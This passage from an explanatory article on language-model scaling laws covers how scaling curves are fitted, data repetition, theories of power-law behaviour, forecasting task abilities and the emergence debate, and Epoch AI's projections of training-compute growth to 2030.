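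Ending a run while the learning rate is still high also makes the fit less accurate. In the same experiments, letting the learning rate decay cut the mean squared error on the test models by 98%, so a typical error shrank to about a seventh. Tuning the settings separately for each combination of model size and data cut the squared error by 50%. Hägele and colleagues (2024) recommend holding the rate constant and lowering it only in a short final stretch, so that one long run can yield several points for the fit, each taken after the rate has been lowered.

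By contrast, it made little difference how Lourie and colleagues counted parameters. They tried six definitions, with and without embeddings and attention, and each gave a reasonable law. Counting did matter a good deal in the 2024 work on the disagreement between Kaplan and Chinchilla, but that work examined how to divide compute between model size and data. Lourie and colleagues were predicting the loss, which is less sensitive to the count.

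The fit also depends on the fitting loss, the quantity that the fitting program minimizes when it adjusts the constants. This is different from the language model's loss. The simplest choice is the sum of squared errors, but then an error ten times as large counts a hundred times as much, so one failed run can shift the whole curve. Like DeepMind, Besiroglu and colleagues used the Huber loss, which squares small errors but grows only in proportion to large ones. It helps with a few outliers, but it can't correct a fit in which most of the small models are badly tuned.

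Even a careful fit leaves the floor highly uncertain. Lourie and colleagues repeated their fit on independent samples of 128 runs each. The curves agreed near the data, but the estimates of irreducible loss varied wildly, and those estimates largely determine the curve when it is extrapolated far enough. This uncertainty affected their comparison of two transformer designs, pre-norm and post-norm, which rescale the numbers inside the network before and after each block, respectively. When each design had its own fitted floor, post-norm appeared to win eventually, at sizes beyond those tested, but pre-norm stayed ahead when they shared one. The researchers could not tell from the data which assumption was right, so they gave more weight to the comparison within the measured range, where pre-norm did better.

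They also worked out how to divide a budget of trial runs among model sizes. Errors at the ends of the fitted range tilt the line more than errors in the middle, and small runs take little compute, so a typical solution is to run very many trials with the smallest models. The expected error from imperfect tuning shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where M is the number of random trials and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, roughly the number of independent settings that matter near the optimum. Quadrupling the trials halves the error if γ is 4 and cuts it to a sixteenth if γ is 1. In their experiments, γ fell towards 1 as models grew. They have not yet run an experiment designed this way.

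### When fresh text runs out

These curves assume that a developer can always get more text. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens and that developers would use it up sometime between 2026 and 2032. If the amount of text is fixed, the data term in the loss formula raises the floor above E. A developer can lower that term by training on the same text more than once.

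Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured how much that helps in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens, and separated the number of unique tokens from the number of passes over them. They found that each further pass is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before. Their formula converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

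D′ = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and the fitted constant R* is about 15.4.

| Passes over the text | Equivalent in fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| No limit | 16.4 |

Repeated text is nearly as useful for training as new text for up to about four passes. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss 0.5% higher than the same model trained on 178 billion fresh tokens. At an exponent of 0.05, that difference in loss still corresponds to 10% of the compute. By 40 passes, extra training barely lowers the loss.

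In this formula, repeating data can stop helping but can't raise the loss. Real models do get worse on held-out text if they repeat a small training set too often, because they begin to memorize it. DeepTech深科技, citing Weng's review, reports that Lovelace and colleagues (2026) added to the loss formula a penalty for overfitting and found that larger models are more sensitive to repetition. The number of safe passes therefore depends on the model as well as the text.

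They also found that stronger regularization reduces the damage. Weight decay, a common form, shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each update, which makes it harder for the model to memorize particular passages. Developers usually set it to 0.1, a value that goes back to GPT-3. In experiments with limited data, the best value for the largest models was 30 times higher. When weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes were tuned together for each model size, the loss followed a power law in model size up to 140 times Chinchilla's ratio of parameters to tokens, or about seven parameters per token. With the usual settings, the models would have overfitted at much lower ratios.

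Part of what looked like a limit set by the data was therefore a limit of the training method, and the 2023 value of R* is probably not universal. Weng cautions that both formulas for repeated data are empirical fits with no theory behind them. Nobody has explained why repeated text loses value in this way, or why some models tolerate repetition better than others.

### Why a power law at all

The same is true of the main curve. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law may summarize how models behave without giving a complete causal mechanism. With a good theory, researchers could calculate the exponent and the floor instead of fitting them, and might know in advance where the curve would bend. Several candidate theories exist, and they make different predictions.

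One group of theories starts from the geometry of the data. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, assume that the data lie on a surface with d dimensions, far fewer than the raw numbers that describe them. A network with N parameters divides this surface into about N regions, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d), and approximates the right answer in each region with a simple linear function. The error of a linear approximation grows as the square of the width, and the loss grows as the square of the error. The loss therefore falls as

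N^(−4/d)

Data with more dimensions should give a flatter curve. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the relation with small artificial networks, for which they could vary the number of dimensions. The relation is harder to test on language because the exponent depends on the floor assumed in the fit. The 2020 exponent for model size, 0.076, assumes no floor and implies about 53 dimensions, while the refitted Chinchilla exponent, 0.348, implies between 11 and 12.

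Another explanation is that models learn many separate skills, some of which are needed far more often than others. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* describes informally how a model first learns common correlations in the text and later the rarer ones. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise by assuming that the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)), much as the k-th most common word in a language appears with a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. If a model has room for only the n most common skills, the remaining loss comes from the others, whose frequencies add up to an amount proportional to n^(−α). If n is proportional to the number of parameters, N, the loss falls as N^(−α). Even if the model learns each skill quite suddenly, the total loss falls smoothly because it is a sum over thousands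 of skills.

This theory also predicts how the loss depends on data. A skill has to appear in the training data some minimum number of times before a model learns it, so the number of skills a model can learn from D tokens grows as D^(1/(1+α)), and the loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). The exponent for data should therefore be smaller than the one for model size, but the measured exponent is larger. The theory predicts 0.071 for data from the 2020 model-size exponent of 0.076, while Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095. It predicts 0.26 from the refitted Chinchilla model-size exponent of 0.348, while the refit gives 0.366. DeepMind's original exponents were in the predicted order, but only because of the fitting error. The simplest version of the theory looks wrong, although the idea that models learn common patterns before rare ones may still be right.

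In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu looks for the cause inside the network. A model of width m represents each token as m numbers, but it has to represent far more than m features of language. It stores each feature as a direction in m-dimensional space. Only m directions can be at right angles to one another, so the features overlap and interfere, an arrangement researchers call superposition. The squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/m, and the part of the loss that comes from interference also falls as 1/m, so doubling the width halves that part.

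If developers increase a transformer's depth and width in proportion, N grows as m³ and this part of the loss falls as N^(−1/3). That is close to the Chinchilla exponents of 0.34 and 0.348, but it is only one match, and the fitted exponent depends on where the fit puts the floor. Under this theory, unlike the geometric one, the exponent comes from the network, so it should be much the same whatever the text is about.

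A more recent theory does predict an exponent for language from measurements of the text itself. The blog post *scaling laws* discusses this work, by Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), which uses two statistics. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as the distance between them grows, which they describe with a power law of exponent β. The second is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer, with exponent γ. This second regularity is the one Hilberg had noticed. With D training tokens, a model can detect only correlations stronger than the statistical noise, which is proportional to D^(−1/2). The context it can usefully draw on then grows as D^(1/(2β)), and the loss falls as

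D^(−γ/(2β))

The formula has no constants to fit. Cagnetta and colleagues found that its predicted slope closely matched their results when they trained models on children's stories and on Wikipedia text. The formula covers only the case where data are the bottleneck, and the models were tiny by current standards. But because it predicts the slope before any training, it is much easier to prove wrong than a theory that explains the slope afterwards.

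All these accounts take it for granted that cross-entropy is the quantity that follows the law. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, question that. They group a model's predictions by how many tokens it rated above the correct one, and then split the loss exactly into three parts:

L = error-entropy + self-alignment − confidence

Error-entropy depends only on the rank of the correct token, and it is low when that token is nearly always at or near the top. Self-alignment measures how far the model's probabilities at each rank are out of proportion to how often the correct token appears there. Confidence is the logarithm of the sum of the typical probabilities at each rank. Suppose the correct token comes first 80% of the time, with a typical probability of 0.7, and second 20% of the time, with a typical probability of 0.1. The loss is then 0.75 nats,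 of which 0.50 comes from error-entropy, 0.02 from self-alignment and 0.22 from confidence. Confidence adds to the loss here because it is subtracted and its value is negative.

Yan and colleagues measured the three parts of the cross-entropy loss in 32 models whose sizes spanned five orders of magnitude. They report that only error-entropy follows a power law in model size. It makes up most of the loss in small models, but its share shrinks as models get larger. They argue that this is why the cross-entropy curve looks straight at first and then flattens.

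The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Across all the models, a power law accounted for 86% of the variation in error-entropy and 84% of the variation in cross-entropy on Wikipedia text, 90% and 87% on web text, and 72% and 67% on computer code. Error-entropy fit a power law much better in one case, the GPT-2 models on code, where a power law explained almost none of the variation in cross-entropy. On web text, however, cross-entropy fit slightly better for two of the three model families. Confidence on web text also followed a power law fairly well in those two families, so it doesn't always behave as randomly as the paper suggests.

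A falling power law plus two roughly constant parts also has the shape of a power law with a floor, but Yan and colleagues attribute the flattening to how models assign probabilities rather than to the text. Error-entropy must have a floor too, however. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a perfect model ranks heads first and is wrong on 40% of tosses. Its loss is 0.67 nats, all of it error-entropy.

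## From lower loss to abilities on tasks

A scaling law predicts how well a larger model will predict text, but developers and regulators usually want to know about its abilities, such as what share of programming problems it will solve. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss on the company's own code in bits per word, and that figure isn't enough to work out the share of problems GPT-4 would solve. Loss could therefore be predictable even if abilities were not, and the evidence that abilities are predictable is much weaker.

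### The two-step method

Researchers usually forecast a larger model's task score in two steps. They use a scaling law to predict the model's loss from its training compute, then convert that loss into a score with a second curve fitted to existing models. They can use the loss on held-out text or the loss on the correct answers to the task's questions.

The second curve is usually S-shaped because scores have a floor and a ceiling. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives 25%, and no model can score above 100%. A common choice is the logistic function:

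score = b + a / (1 + e^(s(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the gap between that score and the ceiling, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between guessing and the ceiling, and s sets how steeply the score rises. In this invented example, b is 25%, a is 75%, L₀ is 2 nats and s is 10.

| Loss (nats) | Score |
|---|---|
| 2.4 | 26% |
| 2.2 | 34% |
| 2.0 | 63% |
| 1.8 | 91% |
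| 1.6 | 99% |

The loss falls by the same amount from each row to the next, but the score rises by about 8 points at either end and 29 in the middle. If all existing models have losses above 2.4 nats, their scores are close to 25%, and a forecaster can hardly tell where the rise will begin. An error of 0.05 nats in the predicted loss changes the predicted score by about 9 points at the midpoint, but by less than one point at a loss of 1.6.

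Some researchers relate scores directly to the scale of training, without using the loss. *Universal scaling law* (2026) converts accuracy to ln((accuracy − b)/(1 − accuracy)), which stretches out both ends of the S-shaped curve, and fits a power law to the result.

### GPT-4's score on coding problems

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a forecast of this direct kind. The task was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and the quantity to predict was the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that produce a working program. OpenAI fitted a power law to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

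−mean of ln(pass rate) = A × C^(−k)

The mean is over problems, and A and k are positive constants. As pass rates approach 100%, the left side approaches zero. Suppose k is 0.2 and a small model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, so that −ln(pass rate) is 4.6. With a thousand times the compute, this value falls to about 1.16, which corresponds to a pass rate of 31%.

Very low pass rates are hard to measure, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The prediction for the third-easiest group, which OpenAI shows in a chart, was very accurate. Predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on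 the easiest group.

This is strong evidence because OpenAI made the predictions in advance and extrapolated a thousandfold. But the method can't cover problems that small models never solve, which are where a new ability would appear. A mean of logarithms also differs from an ordinary benchmark score. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, its average pass rate is 45.5%, while the mean of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 9.5%.

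### Llama 3's score on science questions

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a forecast that used both steps. Meta wanted to predict how its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, would do on ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school multiple-choice science questions. It trained small models, with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, on compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP and identified the compute-optimal model for each budget.

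Meta first fitted a straight line relating training compute to these models' loss on the correct answers, then an S-curve relating that loss to accuracy. The small models alone would have covered little of the S-curve's upper part, so Meta added its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which used about a fiftieth of the new model's compute. The Llama 2 models had a different tokenizer and training data, so Meta had to assume that loss and accuracy were related in the same way for both groups.

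Llama 3 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, 3,800 times as much as the largest of the small runs. The forecast of its benchmark score was only slightly too low. However, Meta shows this result for only one benchmark, which was easy for such a large model. Llama 3 405B scored 96.9% on it after post-training. Scores change little near the top of an S-curve, so even a poor prediction of the loss gives a good prediction of the score there.

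### Abilities that appear suddenly

On other tasks, smaller models' scores did not predict how larger models would perform. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance for models of several sizes and then rose sharply. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not predict it.

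| Task | Model family | Smallest model that succeeded | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
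| Word in Context (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

These thresholds are rough because each model family had only a few sizes. Google's PaLM had versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so the threshold for Word in Context could lie anywhere between the two larger sizes.

The thresholds are not fixed either. On 14 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while GPT-3 and LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, did not. PaLM had fewer parameters and used less training compute than either, and Wei and colleagues suggested that better training data might explain its advantage. By 2024, a Llama 3 model with only 8 billion parameters scored 69% on MMLU, though Meta had trained it on so much text that it used about twice GPT-3's compute.

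Wei and colleagues also measured the cross-entropy loss on the correct answers for six of the BIG-Bench tasks. The loss was already improving in models whose scores were still near chance, so the small models were making progress that did not show up in their scores. The researchers could not predict from the loss when the scores would start to rise.

### When every token has to be right

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

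| Probability that a token is right | Loss per token (nats) | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the first row to the last. The share of answers that are entirely correct stays near zero while accuracy per token improves from very poor to mediocre, then climbs from 11% to 60% as accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.95.

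A small test makes the jump look even sharper. On 100 questions, a model in the first row would usually score zero, the same as a model with no ability, but on 10,000 questions it would get about ten right.

The same reasoning leads from a scaling law for loss to one for scores. The probability of a whole answer is e raised to minus the total loss on its tokens. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) assumes that the loss on every token of a correct answer falls towards zero as the same power of model size, N. The total then falls as that power too, and the chance of passing is

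e^(−c × N^(−α))

where c depends on the task. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's pass rate has the same form, with compute in place of model size. A score that follows this formula can look like a sudden jump on a chart and still be predictable, provided that researchers can measure the tiny pass rates of small models.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on GPT-3 models of several sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only exact answers counted, the ability seemed to appear suddenly for answers four or five digits long. When they scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that would have to change, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on exact answers.

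They also went through a published list of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench. More than 92% appeared under two of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, both all-or-nothing. One requires an exact match with the target text, and the other requires the highest probability on the correct option. They also produced artificial jumps in the scores of image classifiers, which normally improve smoothly, by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

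Schaeffer and colleagues leave open the possibility that language models sometimes gain abilities suddenly. They also acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent. If errors cluster in the same answers, more answers are entirely right than the table shows.

### Why partial credit doesn't settle the dispute

Jason Wei did not think this explained emergence away. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, he replied that people usually want the exact answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and 37 is close but of little use. Partial credit for correct tokens can be even less meaningful than closeness. For example, 4,237 + 5,465 = 9,702, and an answer of 2,702 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000.

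Wei accepted that a smooth measure would be very important if researchers could use it to predict the exact score, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. Some measures seem unsuitable for this. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in a BIG-Bench task where models unscramble words, the number of tokens that must be changed to correct an answer was not closely related to exact-match accuracy, so even a perfect forecast of that number would give only a noisy forecast of accuracy.

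Some jumps remain even under a smoother measure. In one of Wei's examples, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, the cross-entropy loss itself has a large kink. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in their random seeds, which set the starting point and other chance features of training. The results fell into a good cluster and a poor one, even when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. If larger models are more likely to land in the good cluster, a chart with one run per size can show a jump that no change of metric would remove.

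The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues show that a score can rise suddenly without a sudden change in the model. Wei is right that a smooth curve helps forecasters only if they can convert it back into the score they want to predict. GPT-4's pass rates and the Llama 3 forecast show that this conversion sometimes works.

### How multiple-choice scores lose the link with loss

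The ten-token argument doesn't cover multiple-choice questions, where the answer may be a single letter. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how software computes scores on these questions from a model's probabilities. The software starts with the probability that the model gives to the text of the correct option, out of everything it could write next. It divides this by the total probability of all the options and marks the answer correct if no other option has a larger share.

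The last two steps bring in the wrong options. Here is an invented question with four options.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong option | 0.015 | 0.070 |
| Probability of the other two, together | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| Loss on the correct option (nats) | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Correct option's share of the four | 40% | 40% |
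| Result | Right | Wrong |

The larger model gives the correct option three times the probability that the smaller one does, so its loss is lower. But it gives the most tempting wrong option almost five times the probability, and it gets the question wrong. Even a perfect forecast of the correct option's probability would not have been enough to predict that it would get the question wrong.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, using models from five families with up to 13 billion parameters. For each question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the model's score. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the correct option. This fell to about 40% when the score was the correct option's share of the probability given to all the options, and fell further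 when answers were scored as right or wrong. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

Using a smoother score did not make task performance easier to predict from compute. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the options' shares, so it changes gradually and gives credit for near misses. It had removed the apparent jumps from LaMDA's results in the 2023 work, but in the 2024 work it was about as weakly correlated with compute as the correct option's share.

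Forecasters would also need to predict the probabilities of the wrong options, which Schaeffer and colleagues think may be possible. Meta's forecast followed only the probabilities of the correct options. It may have worked partly because averaging over many questions cancels some of the noise from individual questions.

### How often task scores follow a simple trend

A few successful forecasts don't show how often forecasts succeed. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reexamined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, which had reported predictable scaling. They checked whether each task's score was close to a linear function of the loss after applying a simple exponential transformation to the loss. This was true for only 18 tasks, or 39%.

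On some of the other 28 tasks, scores fell as the loss improved, or rose and then fell. On others, scores were very noisy or had no visible trend. On a further group, scores stayed flat and then rose sharply, which an S-curve described better than a line. The 39% figure therefore depends partly on the formula. Allowing S-curves could fit more of the tasks, although it is easier to fit an S-curve afterwards than to predict where it will rise.

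The trend for a task could also change with the details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean trend in another, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a test with yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one set of experiments, but only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers have to check for a trend in their own setting before relying on it, though they say better methods may eventually make forecasts of task performance routine.

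A year later, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, used a small neural network instead of a formula to forecast the scores of language models still in training. They trained the network, which has 19.5 million parameters, on data from 144 public training runs, which combined six model sizes with 24 datasets, and on those models' scores on 66 tasks. Its inputs are a model's scores so far and the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 individual tokens of held-out text.

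Hu and colleagues gave the network the first 20% of new runs and compared its forecasts with the remaining 80%. Its forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, even though the logistic curves used the true later losses. The network's forecast ranges were also reliable, containing 77.6% of the results against a target of 80%. On model families absent from its training data, with up to 12 billion parameters, the network was still more accurate than the logistic curves, whose error was about four times as high as on families in the training data.

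The researchers also trained a version of the network that used only the average probability across tokens and another that used only past scores. On eight of the ten main benchmarks, the version with the average did worse than the one with past scores. The full network, which used the individual probabilities, beat both. Two models can have the same average even if one predicts everything moderately well and the other predicts some text very well and the rest poorly.

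These forecasts are much less ambitious than OpenAI's. Predicting the end of a run from its first 20% is a fivefold extrapolation in compute, and it requires starting that run. Nobody has shown that the network could predict the score of a model a thousand times larger.

### Models of equal loss

If loss is a useful guide to ability, two models with the same loss should have similar scores on tasks even if one is much larger. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) tested this with six sizes of Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All had the same tokenizer and training data, and the researchers could test copies that Meta had saved at many points during training.

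Xia and colleagues measured the average accuracy of one family of models on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench. Accuracy followed the loss, measured as perplexity on held-out text, rather than model size or training compute. Models of different sizes had similar accuracy at the same perplexity, so a small model trained for a long time did about as well as a large one stopped early. For the same compute, smaller models scored higher, apart from the very smallest.

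The saved copies also helped to explain some of the sudden abilities. On tasks where only the largest finished models did well, accuracy rose smoothly during training. Early on, the probabilities of correct and incorrect options both rose, because the models were getting better at predicting text of any kind. Larger finished models were better at predicting even sequences of random tokens. On these tasks, scores improved greatly once perplexity fell below 8, a loss of about 2.1 nats. The probabilities of correct and incorrect options began to diverge at the same perplexity in the two largest models.

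Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found a similar threshold on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. Scores began to improve only when the pretraining loss fell below a certain value. The threshold remained when they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option or the Brier score, which is evidence against the idea that all-or-nothing scoring creates every jump. The result also suggests that loss is more useful than parameter count for describing emergence, because a loss threshold can apply to models of many sizes, while a parameter threshold changes as developers train small models for longer.

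Two models with equal loss can still differ. Xia and colleagues used the difference between a small and a large OPT model to generate text that the small one assigned a higher probability. This text was grammatical but often made little sense, and larger models assigned it lower probabilities. Such differences disappear in an average over ordinary text. The scores were also averages over many tasks, and scores on individual tasks fluctuated much more.

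The larger limitation is that the correspondence between loss and ability can fail when the training data change. Lourie and colleagues, reviewing later experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), report that it holds across changes in model size, design, training settings and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. For example, a model trained on more computer code may predict novels less well but write better programs.

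The choice of held-out text affects which training data look better. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, using HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a description. When they measured loss on held-out text from C4, models with equal loss had equal scores, whichever collection they were trained on. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models had much better scores than RedPajama models with the same loss. C4 excludes most code, so its models predicted code badly, but predicting code has little to do with choosing a sensible ending. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, switching from C4 text to code reversed which collection seemed better.

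A chart of loss against task scores is most reliable within one family of models trained on the same data. Developers change their data between generations, and post-training can widen the differences in scores between models with equal loss, so a threshold measured in one family may not apply to another.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

On a few tasks, models with lower loss scored worse. Larger GPT-3 models were more likely than smaller ones to repeat common falsehoods on TruthfulQA. One explanation is that a model that predicts human writing better also predicts popular mistakes better. A contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize collected more tasks like this.

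One of them, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can judge if a bet was worth taking. The right answer depends on the odds, not on how the bet turned out. In the examples that come before the question, the odds and the outcome always point to the same answer, so a model can wrongly learn to go by the outcome. Accuracy fell with size across earlier OpenAI models, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. One plausible explanation is that small models learn neither rule from the examples, medium-sized ones learn the easy but wrong one, and only larger ones learn to go by the odds.

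The trend on TruthfulQA did not last either. On a multiple-choice version, the largest Gopher model scored more than 20 percentage points above chance, while smaller Gopher models had done no better than guessing. On Word in Context, both GPT-3 and Chinchilla had failed to beat chance when given a single example. The GPT-3 researchers suspected this was because the model processes text in only one direction, and proposed training a model that processes it in both. PaLM later beat chance with the same one-directional design and about eight times GPT-3's compute. A forecaster who extended the earlier results would have predicted continued failure on all three tasks.

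## Forecasts that rest on the curve, premise by premise

Some forecasts of AI progress extrapolate the curve of loss against compute. In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that the supply of useful compute matters most for AI progress. He used this framework to justify a 47% probability that transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution, would arrive before 2043.

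Arguments of this kind have four premises:

1. Training compute will keep growing.
2. Loss will keep falling along the curve as compute grows.
3. Lower loss will bring the abilities in question.
4. Changes in method will not break these relations.

If a forecaster gives each of the four premises an 80% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 41%. If new methods break the trend, abilities could arrive sooner than forecast, because new methods usually use compute more efficiently.

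The premises about compute and loss together give a rate of progress. Suppose that compute grows fourfold a year and that loss follows a power law with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor. Each year then multiplies the loss by

4^(−0.05) ≈ 0.93

so the loss falls by about 7% a year. A loss of 2 nats would fall to 1.87 in one year and 1.41 in five, by which time compute would have grown a thousandfold. With a floor, progress is much slower. The last column of this table starts from Chinchilla's predicted loss under the 2024 constants, of which only 0.16 nats lie above the floor.

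| Yearly growth of compute | Yearly fall in loss, no floor | Fall in the first year, floor of 1.82 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 7.7% | 2.0% |
| 4 times | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2.5 times | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| 1.5 times | 2.0% | 0.6% |

### Training compute will keep growing

This premise rests mainly on the record so far. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, which is 5.8 million petaflop/s-days. Developers used more chips at once, trained for longer and bought better chips. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year. Multiplied together, these two rates roughly match the fivefold annual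 growth in compute.

For Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024), researchers estimated how large a training run various physical constraints would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Estimated supply | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
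| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Time for each batch to pass through the model | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first constraint to limit larger runs. That is 5,000 times the compute of Llama 3's largest model, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed from 5,000 times Llama 3's to about 200 times, or around 6 gigawatts. In a later study with the electricity research institute EPRI, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

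The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, now has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, it could do about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, ten times as much as the Grok 4 run used. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take about 21 million H100s for nine months, roughly as much computing power as all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, the record would rise from 1 gigawatt to 6 gigawatts in a little over two years.

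Money may be a tighter limit than engineering. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* (2025) reports an Epoch AI projection that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would cost $200 billion if trends continued. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) provides a more serious objection, based on tentative estimates of the leading developers' share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic could grow faster than the total because together they had only 15–20% of it.

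Suppose the two start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total keeps tripling. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that they could grow little faster than the total. Fourfold growth would then require the industry's capital spending to more than double every year, even with cheaper chips. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Three doublings from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring annual spending to $8 trillion in 2030, which Epoch AI thinks would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

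Figures from November 2026 suggest that leading developers' compute spending is still growing faster than the supply of AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of recent findings, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If spending stopped growing, progress would slow but not stop, because developers would keep adding chips and the chips would keep improving.

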